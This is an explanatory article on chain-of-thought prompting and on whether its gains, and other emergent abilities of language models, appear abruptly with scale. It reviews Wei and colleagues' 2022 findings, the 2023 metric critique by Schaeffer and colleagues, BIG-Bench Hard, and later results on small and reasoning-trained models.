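# Chain-of-thought gains, model scale and the debate over emergent abilities

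## Chain-of-thought prompting and the definition of an emergent ability

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that a language model writes before its final answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows the model a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, and the model then writes its own reasoning for a new question. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google presented the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They found that it improved scores on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems, but only for models of roughly 100 billion parameters, and they called this an emergent ability.

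A second 2022 paper with the same lead author, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues), defined the term and collected dozens of cases in which large models could do something that smaller ones could not. In 2023 three researchers at Stanford replied that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

The debate since then has involved two claims. The first is that chain-of-thought prompting goes from hurting performance to helping it as models grow. The second is that this change is abrupt and that nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

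### Models, scale and benchmarks

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Its parameters are the numbers that determine those predictions. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), these numbers start out random, and training adjusts them to make the model more likely to turn inputs into the desired outputs. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, comes in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

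Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in a training run. For most of the models in this debate it comes to about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, a token being a word or a piece of one. The largest GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

"Model scale" can mean either parameters or training computation. Wei and colleagues list a training computation of 3.14 × 10²³ operations. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, took about eight times as much. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have now likely exceeded 10²⁶ operations, about forty times PaLM's total.

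In few-shot prompting, the user places a few examples of a task, with their answers, before the new question. The model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The two most important benchmarks here are GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems that need several steps, and BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models.

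### The cafeteria problem

Standard prompting is few-shot prompting with examples that contain only questions and answers. Chain-of-thought prompting puts the reasoning between the question and the answer. The chain-of-thought paper opens with this comparison, slightly condensed here:

| | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Example in the prompt | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many now? Answer: 11. | Same question. Answer: 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. |
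| New question | A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. How many now? | Same question. |
| Model's output | 27 | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. |

The correct answer is 9. The two prompts differ only in the worked example, so comparing their accuracy over a whole benchmark measures how much the written steps contribute. The chain-of-thought gain is accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting minus accuracy with standard prompting, in percentage points. A model that solves 20% of the problems with standard prompting and 35% with chain-of-thought prompting has a gain of 15 points. If chain-of-thought prompting instead lowers its accuracy to 12%, the gain is −8 points.

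For the arithmetic tests, Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and used them on four of their five math benchmarks. They also tested whether the extra text helps only because it gives the model more computation before it answers. In one variant, the model produced a row of dots as long as the equation the problem required. In another, it gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Both variants scored about the same as standard prompting, which suggests that the content of the steps matters and that the steps must come before the answer.

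Developers now train many models to write chains of thought without worked examples in the prompt. The *International AI Safety Report* calls these "reasoning systems". The early evidence on scale comes from prompting the models of 2022, which had no such training.

### The 2022 definition

In "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". They conclude that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. They adapted their general notion of emergence, that quantitative changes in a system lead to qualitative changes in its behavior, from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. The idea goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

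Unlike emergent abilities, some quantities improve predictably as models grow. One is cross-entropy loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the correct text, so lower is better. It falls along a smooth curve that researchers have traced over more than seven orders of magnitude.

For an emergent ability, a graph of models' scores against training computation stays near the level of random guessing up to some scale and then rises clearly above that level. Random guessing scores 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, 50% on yes-or-no questions, and close to zero when the model has to produce a number.

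Three-digit addition in GPT-3 is one of the best-known examples of an emergent ability. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers gave every size of the model 2,000 random problems and accepted only exact answers. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), accuracy was under 1% for versions with less than 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Memorization explains little of this, since OpenAI's researchers found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems in the training data.

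Wei and colleagues put the threshold for three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, where accuracy first rises from near zero. A model of that size still gets more than nine in ten addition problems wrong. No GPT-3 model has between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the shape of the accuracy curve is unknown over most of its rise.

The Word in Context test needed a much larger model. It presents two sentences that share a word and asks whether the word has the same meaning in both, so guessing gives 50%. The largest GPT-3 scored 49.4%, and OpenAI's researchers tried several phrasings of the task without success. They suspected that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. But PaLM, which has the same general type of architecture, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, though not at 62 billion. Scores that stay at chance as models grow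 may therefore only mean that no one has trained a large enough model yet.

Wei and colleagues also sorted the 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They counted 67 emergent tasks and 58 on which scores rose smoothly with scale. On 45 more, no model beat chance, and the remaining 40 fit none of these groups, often because the results were noisy or did not track scale. The sorting involved judgment, because "near-random" has no fixed cutoff. Two of the researchers classified the tasks together and kept only the emergent labels on which both were confident.

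CSET points out that the one-sentence definition of an emergent ability mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, even though Wei and colleagues clearly do not count gradual improvements as emergent. Taken literally, the definition would cover any skill that grows slowly from nothing.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that researchers still have no consensus on a precise definition of an emergent ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) argues that a new capability is not enough to show emergence in the sense used in complexity science. A calculator, for example, has capabilities only because engineers built them in.

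### The rule for techniques

A prompting technique has no chance level, so Wei and colleagues use a separate rule for techniques. They compare a model's performance with and without the technique, and count the technique as emergent if it doesn't improve performance, or harms it, until the model is large enough.

The rule is easy to state in terms of the chain-of-thought gain. Let N be model scale, and let

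gain(N) = accuracy with chain of thought(N) − accuracy with standard prompting(N)

Chain-of-thought prompting counts as emergent if its gain is zero or negative for small models and positive for large ones, regardless of how fast the gain changes. Accuracy with and without chain of thought could both rise smoothly with scale, and the technique would still count as emergent from the point where the two curves cross. A result that meets this definition is therefore evidence that the gain becomes positive, but not that it does so abruptly.

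Wei and colleagues put the point where chain-of-thought prompting begins to outperform standard prompting at about 10²³ training operations, or roughly 100 billion parameters. According to the chain-of-thought paper, smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" reasoning and scored lower than they did with standard prompting. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a summary for general readers by two of the researchers, gives 10²² instead. This is probably a mistake, since the list of thresholds in the paper it summarizes matches the higher number.

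### How far the thresholds vary

That list covers about two dozen abilities and techniques. A selection, in order of training computation:

| Ability or technique | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with a scratchpad (fine-tuned) | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Chain of thought on math word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
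| Chain of thought on StrategyQA | PaLM | 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought without worked examples | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

LaMDA is another family of Google models. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that don't state the intermediate steps needed to answer them. For example, to answer whether a pear would sink in water, a model has to recall the density of a pear and compare it with that of water.

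The scratchpad result is the outlier. A scratchpad is also a set of written intermediate steps, but the model learns to write them through fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. *Show Your Work* (2021) fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems, with the steps of long addition written out. Models with a scratchpad solved the problems above a critical size, while models without one failed even at the largest size.

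The parameter threshold for this technique is about 1,700 times smaller than the one for chain of thought on math word problems. (The ratio may be nearer 1,200, because the paper's appendix lists the LaMDA model with that amount of training computation at 57 million parameters.) The two tasks are hardly comparable, because one model was trained on many thousands of examples of a single fixed procedure, while the other had to solve varied word problems after seeing eight examples. Still, the gap rules out any general minimum model size for using written steps.

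Which task has the lower threshold also depends on how scale is measured. Chain of thought started to help at 62 billion parameters on StrategyQA, with PaLM, and at 68 billion on math word problems, with LaMDA. StrategyQA's threshold is therefore lower in parameters, but it is higher in training computation because PaLM trained on far more text per parameter. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures scale.

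Each threshold is also only the size of the smallest tested model that showed the effect. PaLM comes in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so if the reported threshold is 62 billion, the true threshold could be anywhere between 8 and 62 billion.

Wei and colleagues expect better data, architectures and training methods to lower the scale at which abilities emerge, and they do not claim that any ability requires a specific scale. Their strongest evidence comes from 14 BIG-Bench tasks, including logic grid puzzles and reading comprehension questions. On these tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, while two older and larger models, LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion), stayed near it. This PaLM model had also used slightly less training computation than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. They suggest that the difference may come from PaLM's training data, which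 had more code and more languages, or from the way PaLM splits numbers into digits. Nobody had tested these explanations separately, because the training runs would have cost too much.

Something similar had already happened with instruction following. Fine-tuning on written instructions at first seemed to work only for models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behavior from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

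The paper also considers whether all-or-nothing scoring could make gradual progress look sudden, a possibility that became the center of the 2023 critique.

### Why unpredictable abilities matter for safety

If abilities can appear without warning, tests on small models are a poor guide to the risks of large ones. Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic write that overall loss is predictable, which makes it less risky to invest in larger models, but the specific skills that come with lower loss are not. They compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than the average of a season. Their examples of sudden skills are harmless ones like addition, but they warn that harmful abilities could appear in the same way. CSET gives the example of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities. Such a sudden change could leave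 too little time to put protections in place.

Techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting also make models harder to evaluate. The chain-of-thought paper notes that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A developer might drop a new technique because it lowers a small model's score, even though it would have revealed much stronger abilities in a larger model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treats unpredictable emergence as an obstacle to planning. It also notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

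## How the gain from chain of thought varied with model size

Wei and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on five families of models without fine-tuning any of them. They used five sizes of LaMDA, four of GPT-3, three of PaLM, and one each of UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code. OpenAI had already trained the GPT-3 models to follow instructions, and the researchers could only presume their sizes.

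The tests covered five sets of math word problems, five commonsense tasks and two symbolic ones, such as joining the last letters of two words. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems that the models solved, leaving out the smallest versions of LaMDA and GPT-3:

| Model | Parameters | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
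| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |

In all three model families tested at several sizes, chain-of-thought prompting hurt the small models and helped the large ones. The losses look minor only because the small models solved few problems to begin with. The 8-billion-parameter LaMDA solved half as many problems with chain of thought as without it.

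It is much harder to judge how abruptly the gain changes. PaLM's gain rose by 21 points between 8 and 62 billion parameters and by another 19 between 62 and 540 billion. Each step makes the model eight or nine times larger, so the gain grew fairly steadily on a logarithmic scale of model size. GPT-3's gain seems to jump, but the researchers had no GPT-3 model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold range. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) raises the same problem about PaLM's three sizes.

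### The threshold of 100 billion parameters

The claim that chain of thought helps only at roughly 100 billion parameters is stronger than the results in the same paper. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues say more modestly that it hurts most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. This fits their numbers better. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score on GSM8K, and some much smaller models gained on other tasks:

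- On Sports Understanding, which asks whether a sentence about sports is plausible, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM went from 55.1% to 75.2%.
- On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, UL2 went from 34.2% to 51.4%.

The gain also differed between models of about the same size. The smallest PaLM improved on eight of the ten math and commonsense benchmarks, though usually by less than six points. The 8-billion-parameter LaMDA and the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 each improved on only three.

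Large models did not always benefit either. On CommonsenseQA, chain of thought lowered the score of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 79.5% to 73.5% and that of Codex from 82.3% to 77.9%. It also lowered the largest LaMDA's score on a set of algebra questions by five points. Only the 540-billion-parameter PaLM improved on all ten benchmarks.

The gain from chain of thought depends heavily on how many steps a problem needs. With chain of thought, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's accuracy rose from 7.3% to 73.7% on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems but fell from 87.9% to 85.6% on single-step problems, most of which it could already solve directly.

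Some of the smallest models' scores are poor measures of reasoning. On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, chain of thought lowered the smallest LaMDA model's score from 46.4% to 24.9%, far below chance. Wei and colleagues found that small models often repeated themselves or never gave a usable final answer, which would explain such a score. Standard prompting had similar problems. Two of the smaller GPT-3 models scored exactly 0% with it on Sports Understanding, so their apparent gains from chain of thought on that task mean little.

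*Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022), a survey, nonetheless repeats that there is no gain below 100 billion parameters, and *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) still quotes the original claim. *A Survey of Large Language Models* describes the same results more carefully, saying that gains appear above 60 billion parameters and become clearer above 100 billion. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a Google blog post by Wei and Tay (2022), associates substantial gains with 10²⁴ training operations, ten times the scale at which the emergence paper says the gains begin.

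### What the larger models got right

To find out why scale helps, Wei and colleagues read the largest LaMDA model's reasoning on 50 GSM8K problems it got wrong. Of these chains of thought, 46% were almost right, with a minor error such as a miscalculation or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors in understanding or coherence.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" sorted 45 errors made by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM into three groups. In 20 cases the model had misunderstood the question, in 18 it had left out one step, and the other 7 included invented facts and repeated text. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM fixed a substantial share of the errors in each group.

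In one of these problems, Tracy cuts a wire 4 feet long into pieces 6 inches long, and the model has to work out how many pieces there are. The lengths are in different units, so the solution takes two steps:

4 feet × 12 inches per foot = 48 inches

48 inches ÷ 6 inches per piece = 8 pieces

The larger PaLM wrote exactly these steps. The smaller one wrote that cutting the wire into 6-inch pieces gives 4 × 6 = 24 pieces. The sentence reads well and the multiplication is correct, but multiplying the two numbers doesn't answer the question. The researchers call this kind of reasoning fluent but illogical.

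In another problem, the smaller model skipped a step. A $40 grocery bill has a 25% fee, a $3 delivery charge and a $4 tip added to it. The smaller model added the fee and the delivery charge correctly but left out the tip and answered $53. The larger model got the correct total of $57.

These examples help explain why the gain grows with model size, but not why it is negative for the smallest models, because the 62-billion-parameter PaLM already gained 20 points from chain of thought. The researchers looked only at problems that the smaller model had failed, so they would have missed any new mistakes by the larger one. They also note that larger models have usually been trained with more computation.

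Smaller models did poorly partly because they made arithmetic mistakes. When Wei and colleagues ran the equations in UL2's reasoning through a calculator, its chain-of-thought score on MAWPS, a set of mostly short word problems, rose from 19.1% to 42.7%, compared with 16.6% under standard prompting. UL2 had therefore often set up the right steps but miscalculated the results. But on the harder GSM8K problems, the calculator raised its score only from 4.4% to 6.9%.

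### Changing the prompt

Besides the variants with dots and with the reasoning after the answer, Wei and colleagues tried a prompt that asks for only an equation before the answer. The largest LaMDA scored as follows:

| What the model wrote | GSM8K (%) | MAWPS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 |
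| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 |

Reasoning written after the answer did not work as well as reasoning written before it, which suggests that the examples do more than help the model recall relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation before the answer helped on MAWPS, where many questions translate directly into one, but not on GSM8K. The researchers tested these variants on their large models, so the results do not explain why written steps fail to help small ones.

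The examples in the prompt also affect the score. When three of the researchers independently wrote reasoning for the same example questions, LaMDA's GSM8K score ranged from 14.3% to 17.6%, always well above the 6.5% from standard prompting. Scores varied much more on a task about tracking coin flips, from 71.4% to 99.6%. When the task was to reverse a list of five items, two of the researchers failed to write a chain-of-thought prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved it perfectly. A small model that fails with one set of examples might therefore succeed with another.

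### BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which Suzgun and colleagues assembled in 2022, extended the comparison to 23 varied tasks from BIG-Bench. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), Suzgun's team dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human scores. They kept only tasks scored by multiple choice or exact match, which gives credit only for the right answer. They then removed every task on which the best reported model had already beaten the average human rater.

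On some of the remaining tasks, scores rose with model size when the models used chain of thought but not when they answered directly. One example is Web of Lies, where a model has to work out from a series of statements whether a person is telling the truth. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) cites BBH among its evidence that reasoning appears only at around 100 billion parameters.

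The flat curves made this look like emergence, because large models' ability to do the task could not be predicted from small models' direct answers. But the flat curves may only mean that answering directly is a poor way to do the task. The selection of tasks also favored flat curves, since it removed tasks that models could already do well without chain of thought.

Further training, as well as more parameters, could raise scores that had stayed flat as models grew. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) briefly trained PaLM further on its original data, partly by having it fill in missing passages. This added only 0.16% to the largest version's training text. On Navigate and Geometric Shapes, two BBH tasks, the retrained 8-billion-parameter model beat the original 540-billion-parameter one without any chain of thought. Tay and colleagues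 suspect that the new training suited these tasks because it let the model use the text on both sides of a word.

It is also unclear what models learn from the worked examples. A team led by Schaeffer, also the lead author of the 2023 critique of emergent abilities, rewrote the BBH examples so that the reasoning was nonsense but the answers were right. In one example, the reasoning was that English does not permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" means "not True". On average, Codex did almost as well with these examples as with valid ones, and better than when it answered directly. At least three of the original BBH prompts also contained logical errors.

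This is consistent with the results for dots. The model apparently needs to write words before it answers, but the examples do not need to be logically valid. However, the experiment covered only one model, and a model given invalid examples may still reason validly.

By 2025 the best models were scoring above 90% on BBH. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones that test similar skills. They wanted to fix other weaknesses as well:

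- Guessing worked too well. Eight of the tasks had only two possible answers, and another five had at most five.
- Some questions had shortcuts. In Geometric Shapes, a drawing with exactly three line commands was always a triangle.
- The questions were short, averaging about 700 characters, and usually took only a few steps.

"BIG-Bench Extra Hard" made each new task harder until two Google models both scored below 70% on it. The best general-purpose model tested then averaged 9.8% across the tasks, and the best model trained specifically to reason averaged 44.8%. Both averages are harmonic means, which a few very low scores pull down sharply. Training on reasoning probably accounts for much of the gap, but the two models may differ in other ways.

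### Small models since 2022

Some models with fewer than 10 billion parameters now gain more from chain of thought on GSM8K than the largest PaLM did. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. They gave the models no worked examples, only an instruction either to reason step by step or to give just the answer. With reasoning, Llama's score on GSM8K rose from 9% to 85% and Qwen's from 20% to 90%.

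They also tested StrategyQA and 23 subtasks of BBH. Across all 25 tasks, the average gain was 23 points for Llama and 25 for Qwen. Both models did worse with chain of thought on two tasks, movie recommendation and a wordplay task called Ruin Names.

Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, seem to report the opposite, with plain questions working about as well as chain-of-thought prompts, or better, on GSM8K. They conclude that recent training has already built reasoning into the models, and that long instructions may confuse small ones.

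The two results fit together once "direct" prompting has a precise meaning. Srivastava and colleagues asked the question without telling the model to skip the reasoning, while Mehrafarin and Konstas allowed only an answer. The table combines their GSM8K scores, with the plain questions coming from the earlier study:

| Model | Only the answer allowed (%) | Plain question (%) | Told to reason step by step (%) |
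|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 83 | 85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | 92 | 90 |

The studies scored answers differently, so small differences between their results mean nothing. But scores with the plain question are clearly much closer to those with chain of thought than to those with a direct answer, probably because these models write out their steps without being asked. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) note in *To CoT or not to CoT?* that Llama 3.1 does this by default on reasoning problems.

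Comparisons from 2022 and 2026 measure different things. Wei and colleagues mostly measured how much a chain-of-thought prompt improved models that had not been trained to reason step by step. Newer models learn to reason this way in training, so the measured gain is largely how much worse they perform when instructed not to.

The newer results rule out a general threshold of 100 billion parameters, but not necessarily one in training computation. According to Srivastava and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the usual estimate gives:

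6 × 7 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10²³ operations

Qwen 2.5 7B is not a small model when measured by training computation. It used more than twice as much as the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, and well over the 10²³ operations at which the emergence paper put the start of the gain.

The smallest Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters, is a better test because training it took only about 5 × 10²² operations. Srivastava and colleagues found that it solved 47% of GSM8K problems from plain questions, as many as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had solved with chain of thought. However, the model was free to write out its steps, so that score alone does not show how much it gained from chain of thought. Familiarity with the benchmark may also raise newer models' scores. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen's score fell from 85% to 68% on altered versions of the problems, although the alterations may have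 made them harder.

The gain also depends on the kind of task. Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and found average gains of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, models averaged 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without it. The researchers also tested 14 models, partly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Up to 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. This fits the losses that GPT-3 and Codex had on CommonsenseQA in 2022.

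A small model may also be able to reach an answer without writing most of the steps. Mehrafarin and Konstas changed Llama's internal state once, just before it answered directly. Its average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, higher than the 69% it reached with ordinary chain of thought, and it wrote about 19 tokens per question instead of 197. But they built each change from the model's own chain of thought on the same question and used the correct answer to decide which parts to draw on, so the method cannot yet solve a question whose answer is unknown.

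### Models trained to reason

Developers can also train small models to reason, for example through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Srivastava and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, whose developers distilled its abilities into models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters.

Huang and Chang describe a project from 2022, the first year of the debate, that fine-tuned PaLM and another Google model on about 1,800 tasks, including some with written reasoning. Its researchers found that the examples with reasoning were critical for keeping the models' reasoning abilities.

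*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) tests two models trained to reason, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and compares several attempts by the same model at the same question. On every benchmark, the shortest attempt was right more often than the longest or a randomly chosen one. All of the attempts included reasoning, so the comparison does not measure how well the models would do without it.

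## The argument that the choice of metric creates the jumps

Most scores in this debate treat an answer as either right or wrong. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such scoring can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. They define emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable changes in models' outputs as the models grow, which is narrower than the 2022 definition. They do not dispute that large models can do things small ones cannot.

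### From smooth loss to sudden success

The argument starts from cross-entropy loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters N, where c and α are constants and α is negative:

loss(N) = (N / c)^α

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Turning this around gives:

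p = e^(−loss)

As the loss falls towards 0, p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the right answer is L tokens long and that the metric is exact match, so all L tokens have to be right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, then:

exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance is a more forgiving metric. It counts how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the right answer, so lower is better. If the model only ever replaces tokens with wrong ones, the expected distance is L × (1 − p). For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics give:

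| Chance p that a token is right | Loss per token | Exact match (%) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

If a model has an independent probability p of getting each token of a five-token answer right, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, the model makes one fewer mistake per answer on average each time, but its exact-match score rises by 14 percentage points and then by 42.

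Under this power law, exact match moves the accuracy curve to the right on a logarithmic scale of model size without changing its shape. Requiring L correct tokens multiplies the loss by L, which has the same effect as making the model smaller. For example, if loss halves whenever a model becomes four times larger, a model must be 25 times larger to reach the same accuracy on five-token answers as on one-token answers. This shift can put the flat part of the curve within the range of sizes that researchers test.

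Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent and that the error rate is not constant. They defend the formula by arguing that its curves look like the published ones. In an appendix, they also acknowledge that one step uses an approximation most mathematicians would object to.

### Low accuracy that looks like zero

A small test set can also hide gradual improvement. On a test of 100 questions, a model can score 0% or 1% but nothing in between. A model with a 25% chance of getting each token right would solve about 0.1% of five-token problems, so it would have a 90% chance of scoring zero on such a test. A model with a 10% chance per token would be about 100 times less accurate on these problems but would almost always score zero too. Testing too few large models can also make a curve look abrupt.

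In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured very low accuracy without adding new questions. They asked a model the same question up to 100,000 times, stopped at the first correct answer, and estimated its success rate from the number of attempts. Small models had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size. Wei and colleagues had listed one of the tasks, naming a film from a row of emojis, as emergent.

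This method keeps exact match as the goal, so it avoids the question of whether partial credit is appropriate. But it doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses would hide any small improvement.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two examples. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly.

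They then generated more test problems, and every model scored above chance even with exact match. As the formulas predict, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to it.

### Jumps in BIG-Bench

For most other models, the researchers had to rely on published results. They reasoned that a real change in a model should show up under any reasonable metric, so they looked at which of BIG-Bench's 39 metrics produced jumps. To find candidates, they used a formula from earlier work on the benchmark:

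emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) ÷ typical change from one model size to the next

The typical change is the square root of the median squared change, and the score is negative if the best result comes from a smaller model than the worst result does. At most five of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. The researchers also checked Jason Wei's hand-labeled list of emergent abilities and found that two metrics, exact match and multiple choice grade, accounted for over 92% of them. Multiple choice grade is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

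The 92% figure is hard to interpret by itself, because metrics used on many tasks will also account for many of the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues add that some jumps could be due to chance, because BIG-Bench contains so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number at about a million, but the figures they give (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families) multiply to only 88,000.

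LaMDA's outputs were public, so the researchers could rescore them with the Brier score. For a question with two options, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives the right option, so lower is better. If this probability rises from 0.3 to 0.45 and then to 0.55 as models grow, the multiple choice grade stays at 0 and then jumps to 1, while the Brier score falls steadily from 0.49 to 0.30 to 0.20.

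LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, but Leonardo Berti and colleagues note in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that this test covered only three tasks. They also say that one of them, matching Swahili and English proverbs, had shown no jump under the original metric, although Wei and colleagues had listed it as emergent.

### Creating jumps in image models

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of such jumps in image models, so they tried to create some. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photos. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photos with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for getting several images right at once.

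The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers an analogy in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). The height an athlete can jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises sharply.

The image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump when the underlying error falls smoothly. They are weaker evidence about language models, because the researchers chose the cutoffs and group sizes to produce the effect.

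### How far the critique goes

The paper's conclusion is more modest than its title. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", and they accept that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly.

Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". His paper's experiments don't establish this, because they smooth out known jumps, whereas a forecast would have to use small models to predict when a larger one will succeed. The computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly says in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when.

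The argument also assumes that loss on the task falls smoothly. Overall loss could fall smoothly even if models learn individual skills suddenly, as long as they learn them at different sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss such a hypothesis and think it deserves more study. Some later experiments, such as those in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found sharp changes even with the Brier score.

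### Loss and partial credit in the 2022 paper

A year before the critique, Wei and colleagues had called all-or-nothing scoring "at best an incomplete explanation" of emergence, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that the usual metric for those tasks is also all-or-nothing.

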